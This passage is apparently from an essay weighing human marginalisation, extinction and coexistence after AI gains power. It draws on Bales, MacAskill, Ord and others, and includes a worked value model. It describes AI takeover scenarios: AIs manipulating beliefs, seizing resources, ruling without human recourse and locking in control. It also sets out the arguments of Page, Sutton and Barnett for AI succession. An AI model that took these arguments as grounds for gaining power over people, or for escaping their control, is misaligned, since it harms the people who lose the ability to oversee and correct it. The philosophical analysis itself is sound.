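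Neglected people would do badly by every standard. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that treats human decisions as a source of error or a security risk and gradually removes people from government. Such a state could be highly efficient while its citizens struggled to keep basic autonomy and dignity.

Theories of welfare disagree most about manipulated people, whom AIs keep content by controlling what they believe and want. A hedonist could consider their lives the best of all. A preference theorist has to decide whether to count the desires people have or the ones they would have formed with accurate information. An objective-list theorist would object that such people know little about their own situation.

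Sharma and colleagues' definition of situational disempowerment helps to show what has gone wrong, because it concerns what actually happens rather than what people are capable of. Someone preparing a public comment on a policy might absorb an assistant's view that economic needs should override environmental protection, and so not write a comment that reflects their own values, even though they still could. If this happened to most voters, election results could reflect only what AIs had taught people to want, even without fraud.

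Hedonism, which rates the manipulated life so highly, may also favour replacing humans altogether. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which live in constant bliss without autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist might think this future had lost almost everything of value, but a hedonist might think ordinary human lives wasted resources that could support happiness machines.

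### Three ways to lose power

Welfare is only part of what people might lose. Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. An agent has *power over* people if it can get them to do things they would not otherwise do, and *power to* if it can do many things itself. Power over people need not harm them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit.

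Bales then describes three forms of disempowerment. In *domination*, AIs have illegitimate power over people. In *incapacitation*, people can no longer build good lives because, for example, they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. In *disenfranchisement*, humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Each can occur without the others. AIs that stripped Earth of resources would incapacitate people without giving them orders. Humans might also keep control of Earth while AIs built a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People could then run their own affairs and live well, but would have no say in most of what happened.

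The common argument that humans must lose power if AIs gain it holds only for domination, which always has a victim. Power to do things can grow without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while patients become healthier and more able to do what they want. An argument that powerful AIs would disempower people therefore has to explain why the AIs would take things people need or use their power to control them.

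Bales finds that the case for domination depends on a surprisingly narrow set of conditions. AIs would have to be strong enough to control people, but weak enough to benefit from human labour or fear human interference. Force would also have to work better than trade. Far stronger AIs would gain little from giving people orders, but they could still incapacitate people by taking land and energy. How much they took would depend on their goals. An AI that wanted to give good advice on one share purchase would need little, whereas one that wanted to make as much money as possible, for ever, might never have enough. Bales thinks the existing arguments for expecting such ambitious goals are speculative.

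Extinction would end all human capacity and influence. It would also end domination, since nobody would be left to dominate, so domination alone is a poor measure of how bad an outcome is. By any measure of what people can do, people who were marginalised but comfortable would be far better off than the dead, because they could still marry, worship, argue and choose how to spend the day.

But their position might not last. Bales points out that many important decisions are now in the hands of people who care whether humanity continues, and that disenfranchisement would remove this protection. Suppose that each year there was a 0.1 percent chance that the AIs in charge would find another use for Earth and let everyone die. The chance that humans would survive for 1,000 years would be

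0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A comparison between marginalisation and extinction at a single moment therefore makes marginalisation look safer than it may be.

### Whether people can be free under a kind master

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are unfree if someone else could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. An enslaved person with a gentle owner is still a slave, because the owner may become cruel and the slave could do nothing about it. Bales cites the philosopher Philip Pettit for the idea that power can dominate without anyone using it, and Robert Sparrow for applying it to AI in *Friendly AI Will Still be our Master*. If AIs ran armies and economies, they could compel people to do almost anything. People might live better if the AIs were kind, but on this view they would still be unfree because they would depend on that kindness.

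By this argument, coexistence would require people to have some means of stopping AIs that ignored them, such as courts whose orders AIs could not evade. People would need this even if AIs consulted them and usually did what they asked. Bales notes that AIs might build institutions that limited their own power over humans, perhaps because some AIs cared about people and did not trust the rest. A republican would still ask whether AIs could abolish those institutions without human consent.

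The argument shows why comfortable marginalisation would be a loss even if nothing bad ever happened, but not that the loss would be nearly as bad as death. Most people who live under rulers they cannot remove still want to go on living.

### Whether people have much influence to lose

One reply is that marginalisation would change little for most people, who already have almost no say over history. One vote in an electorate of 100 million almost never decides an election, yet many voters have happy and meaningful lives. Chin and colleagues mention a broader version, that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it.

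The reply is convincing about welfare. If people can live well without personally influencing history, AI rule would not by itself make their lives miserable. The reply is weaker about agency, because people who have almost no influence alone can have a great deal together. Millions of campaigners for women's suffrage changed the law in one country after another, whereas marginalised people could organise just as well and still change nothing.

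People who leave big decisions to others today also have some protection because those others are human. Politicians and company directors breathe the same air as everyone else, have families and eventually die. AIs might share none of these reasons to keep the world fit for people. For someone who cares only about living well, the main danger of marginalisation may be that a good life is not guaranteed to last.

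### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Some philosophers put permanent marginalisation in the same category as extinction because of their effects on the distant future. Bostrom, whom Bales quotes, uses the term existential risk for extinction and other events that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of intelligent life from Earth to develop in desirable ways. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes losing this potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These are extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and an *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value.

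Ord thinks humanity could last for billions of years. If so, the people alive at any one time are a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live, and most of the value that extinction would destroy is in the future. A permanent dystopia could destroy nearly as much value without killing anyone.

Comfortable marginalisation does not fit neatly into this scheme. A world of ten billion happy people is hardly a dystopia by ordinary standards, and it counts as an existential catastrophe only by comparison with what humanity might otherwise have achieved. Bostrom's definition also refers to intelligent life from Earth, which would include AIs. If AIs built a wonderful civilisation, they might fulfil the potential of that life even after humans had died out. So whether either outcome is an existential catastrophe depends on how much the AIs' own future is worth.

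### A worked comparison

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, containing about 10²² stars. Suppose that humans keep half of all reachable resources if they coexist with AI, and a billionth if they are marginalised. Even the billionth would be 20 galaxies, or more than 1,000 stars for every person now alive.

Let *h* be the share of resources that humans keep, and let AIs use the rest. Set the value of all reachable resources in human hands at 1, and let *k* be how much good AIs do with the same resources, compared with humans. The value of the future is then

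V = h + k(1 − h).

If only human lives matter, *k* is 0 and value is proportional to the resources humans have. If AI lives matter too, *k* could be any number, including a negative one if those lives are full of suffering.

Someone who cares only about people now alive needs a different scale, because nobody can enjoy 1,000 stars much more than one. On this scale, the rest of those people's lives has an average value of 1 under coexistence and, by assumption, 0.9 under comfortable marginalisation.

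| What matters | Extinction | Marginalisation | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources only (k = 0) | 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.5 |
| People now alive | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Human and AI lives, with AIs doing half as much good (k = 0.5) | 0.5 | Just above 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Human and AI lives, with AIs doing equal good (k = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human and AI lives, with AIs doing twice as much good (k = 2) | 2 | Just below 2 | 1.5 |

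If only human resources matter, marginalisation is almost as bad as extinction. Certain marginalisation would be worth no more than a one-in-500-million chance of coexistence, with extinction otherwise. But for people now alive, moving from extinction to marginalisation achieves 90 percent of the possible gain. Most disagreements about whether marginalisation is as bad as extinction probably reflect whether people count human resources or the effects on people now alive.

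When AI lives are included, coexistence is better than marginalisation by about (1 − *k*)/2, and marginalisation is better than extinction by (1 − *k*) billionths. The first gap is about 500 million times the second, unless *k* is exactly 1 and both are zero. If AIs do more good than humans with the same resources (*k* > 1), both gaps become negative and the order reverses. But the survival of marginalised humans never makes more than a tiny difference to the total, because AIs have nearly everything either way.

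Both of the simplest views lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. Few people would bet the lives of ten billion contented people on a chance of one in 500 million. But if falling birth rates ended humanity 200 years from now, almost nobody alive today would lose anything, so concern for present people alone gives hardly any reason to prevent it. The scores for present people also depend on how marginalisation happens. Greenblatt guesses that 35 percent of people would die in takeovers that humanity survives. In this example, that would lower the score from 0.9 to about 0.59, and a life of neglect could lower it much further.

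A compromise is to say that each additional unit of resources adds less value than the last. If the human part of the future were worth h/(h + 10⁻¹²), marginalisation would score 0.999 and coexistence almost exactly 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse think views like this are hard to defend. The universe probably contains many other civilisations, and if extra value counts for less when there is already plenty, humanity's contribution would be a small addition to an enormous total. Over such a small range the curve would be almost straight, so twice the resources would still be worth about twice as much. One could avoid this by ignoring value elsewhere, but it seems odd for the value of saving a civilisation to depend on who is responsible for it.

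### How good a future under human control would be

The comparison is between what AIs would do with resources and what humans would actually do with them, which might be far worse than the best humans could do. MacAskill's main contribution to this debate is to ask how large that gap is. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he separates *surviving* (avoiding catastrophes such as extinction and permanent disempowerment) from *flourishing* (how good the future is if humanity survives).

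Suppose that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 percent of what it could. Removing every risk to survival would add

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02,

or 2 percent of the value of the best future. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of those futures from 10 to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing the whole risk. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, but he also thinks it may be harder to improve the long-run future than to prevent catastrophes. He therefore puts the two tasks at roughly equal priority.

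In this calculation, permanent disempowerment, like extinction, has almost no value. That matches the table's first row, but anyone who mainly cares about people now alive would be seriously mistaken to group the two together.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect so little of surviving civilisations because a single moral error could waste most of a future that looked wonderful. People might treat conscious digital workers as property, for example, or let whoever arrived first claim whole galaxies. If the value of the future were the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its average would be

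(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

or about 3 percent of the maximum. Five is an arbitrary number, and the factors might not be independent or multiply in this way. Still, the example shows why keeping humans in charge would not by itself secure a good future. It also makes it easier for an AI civilisation to compete, since it would have to match only what humans were likely to achieve.

### The case for succession

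Several prominent people in technology think an AI civilisation could be as good as a human one, or better. Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* how Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued to Elon Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring carbon-based life over silicon-based life. Page had a point, because if a digital mind could love, suffer and make discoveries as a person does, its material would be a poor reason to value it less.

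Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, defended succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession is inevitable, and that people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring. But inevitability would not make succession good. Parents may be glad when their children surpass them, but they do not expect their children to take their property while they are alive.

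Barnett, who has also modelled how AI could push wages below subsistence, makes a more careful argument in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He says people who expect an AI civilisation to be worthless often compare it with an ideal human one. But real people spend most of their money on themselves and their families, and few try to do as much good as possible. AIs that learned from human culture might well be conscious and want things worth having. Barnett therefore sees no strong reason to expect their civilisation to be much worse than ours.

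MacAskill agrees that this is the right comparison. If AIs would carry on without humans, preventing extinction cannot be defended on the ground that any civilisation is better than none. One has to believe that the AI civilisation would be worse. MacAskill suspects that most readers believe this, but doubts that they have better grounds for it than for an opinion about whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better distant future.

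The same reasoning applies to extinctions that AIs do not survive. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would probably evolve and rebuild civilisation eventually. He also puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50 percent. If both chances were 50 percent and independent, there would be a 25 percent chance that the region stayed empty. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75 percent less than it first appears, assuming the replacements were as good as humans.

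### Whether AIs would have lives of their own

The most serious objection to succession is that AIs might feel nothing. A galaxy full of intelligent machines without experiences would contain no welfare. Nobody knows how to test for consciousness in a system that has learned from human writing how conscious beings talk, so *k* could be zero even if AIs appeared delighted with their civilisation.

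*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes four futures, according to whether AIs are conscious and whether people believe that they are:

| | People believe AIs are conscious | People do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs are conscious** | High risk of human disempowerment | Medium risk |
| **AIs are not conscious** | High risk | Medium risk |

The risk to humans is higher when people believe AIs are conscious, because they may then grant AIs rights, which could give AIs more ways to exploit human trust. Conscious AIs might also retaliate for bad treatment. In deciding whether AIs should succeed humans, the worst mistake would be to hand over the future to AIs that people wrongly believed were conscious, since humans would lose their influence and nobody would benefit. But if AIs are conscious and people deny it, humans could keep control and use it to mistreat far more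 conscious AIs than there are people.

Wrongly keeping control over AIs would be easier to correct than wrongly giving it up, because a society could still give AIs more freedom once it understood consciousness better. If it had already handed over all its power, it could not take it back after finding out that the AIs felt nothing.

### What succession would owe to living people

Even if AIs were certainly conscious and did twice as much good as humans with the same resources, the table gives almost no support for letting humanity die. Extinction would be better than marginalisation by only a billionth, while people now alive would lose everything. Anyone who gives even slight weight to the wishes of living people should want AIs to spare them. The best argument for succession therefore supports, at most, a future in which AIs have most of the resources and humans live on.

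It also does not settle who may decide. Bales suggests that a society in which AIs had most of the influence might be just once it existed, if the AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered people. That would not make creating one a good idea. A couple who have a child must share their home with it, but they had no duty to have the child. Likewise, living people wrong no one by refusing to create their successors, because AIs that never exist have no complaint.

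Supporters of succession might answer that this reasoning would let each generation put its own comfort ahead of immense future good. That answer has some force if *k* is well above 1. But living people would have to give up their place in the world for a benefit that depends on an unsolved question about consciousness, and they could not undo this if the guess was wrong.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

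Survival is worse than extinction if the bad in people's lives outweighs the good and nothing will ever change that. Where this point lies depends on how heavily suffering counts. In draft work, MacAskill tentatively gives bad things such as suffering four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. Suppose that a neglected person has nine pleasant hours for every equally intense hour of suffering. With a weight of four, the balance for each ten hours is

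9 − 4 = 5,

so the life is well worth living. With a weight of ten it is −1. People who agree on every fact about a marginalised population could therefore disagree about whether its survival was a good thing.

The survivors' own opinions about whether their lives are worth living should carry a lot of weight. People in severe hardship usually want to go on living, and an outsider who calls their lives worthless is more likely to be mistaken than they are. Those opinions would deserve less weight if AIs had manipulated the survivors into being content or made it impossible for them to say otherwise.

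An indifferent AI would have little reason to keep people alive in misery, since they would still use resources. Cruelty needs some other motive, such as carrying out a threat. Human rulers may be a more likely source of cruelty. MacAskill argues that the kind of person who becomes a global dictator is more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. AI police and a much longer lifespan could keep such a ruler in power far longer than any in history. Preventing AI takeover would not prevent this outcome, because a small group that kept control of AI could still bring it about.

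Digital minds could suffer on a larger scale than any human population, because their owners could copy them quickly and run them for as long as the owners liked. Researchers call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale an *s-risk*. In the worked comparison, it corresponds to a negative *k*. If *k* is −0.5, extinction and marginalisation both score about −0.5, far below an empty universe, even if the humans who remain under marginalisation live comfortably. Coexistence scores 0.25.

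### How much a chance of recovery is worth

Marginalised people might one day regain control, whereas extinct people could not. Let *r* be the chance that marginalisation eventually gives way to coexistence. If only human resources matter, its value becomes roughly

10⁻⁹ + r/2.

Even if *r* is only one in a million, the second term is 500 times as large as the first. Someone who cares about the very long run should therefore value the survival of marginalised people almost entirely for the possibility of recovery. A recovery that takes centuries would not benefit people now alive, for whom comfort in the meantime matters far more.

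The possibility of recovery can even justify surviving a period that is worse than extinction. If recovery brings a gain of G and failure a loss of B, survival is better when

r > B / (G + B).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.1, the chance of recovery has to be above about 9 percent. If the loss is as large as the gain, it has to be above 50 percent.

Sienicki and Sienicki judge whether a loss of human influence is permanent by whether the means of restoring it remain. Those means could disappear gradually, so a chance of recovery may not last. Suppose that people have a 10 percent chance of regaining control in each decade. If that chance never falls, they will almost certainly succeed in the end. If it halves every decade, their chance of ever succeeding is about 19 percent, and nearly nine tenths of that comes in the first 30 years.

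MacAskill gives reasons to expect that the chance of a regime losing power will fall over time. A ruler who is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. AIs could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of the original enforcer in many places and using them to check whether its successors had changed. Rulers could also design later generations to approve of the regime, and would then hardly need to watch them. Death, new inventions and foreign rivals have ended most past regimes, but advanced technology could make all three less of a threat.

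Marginalised people could still recover power if AIs changed their values, quarrelled with one another or decided to return it. But MacAskill points out that a ruler who could give up power and never does lasts as long in practice as one who cannot. Recovery would therefore depend on AIs changing their minds, even though they would have every means of preventing such a change.

The best time to protect the possibility of recovery is therefore before humans lose control, and waiting to give AIs power would sacrifice very little in the long run. Ord estimates that we lose only about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies each year. If humanity spent 1,000 years deciding how much power to give AIs, it would lose about one five-millionth of the resources it could have reached. Even on the view that values resources most, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome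 by more than one five-millionth. People now alive might lose much more by waiting, because a long delay could postpone medical advances that would save their lives.
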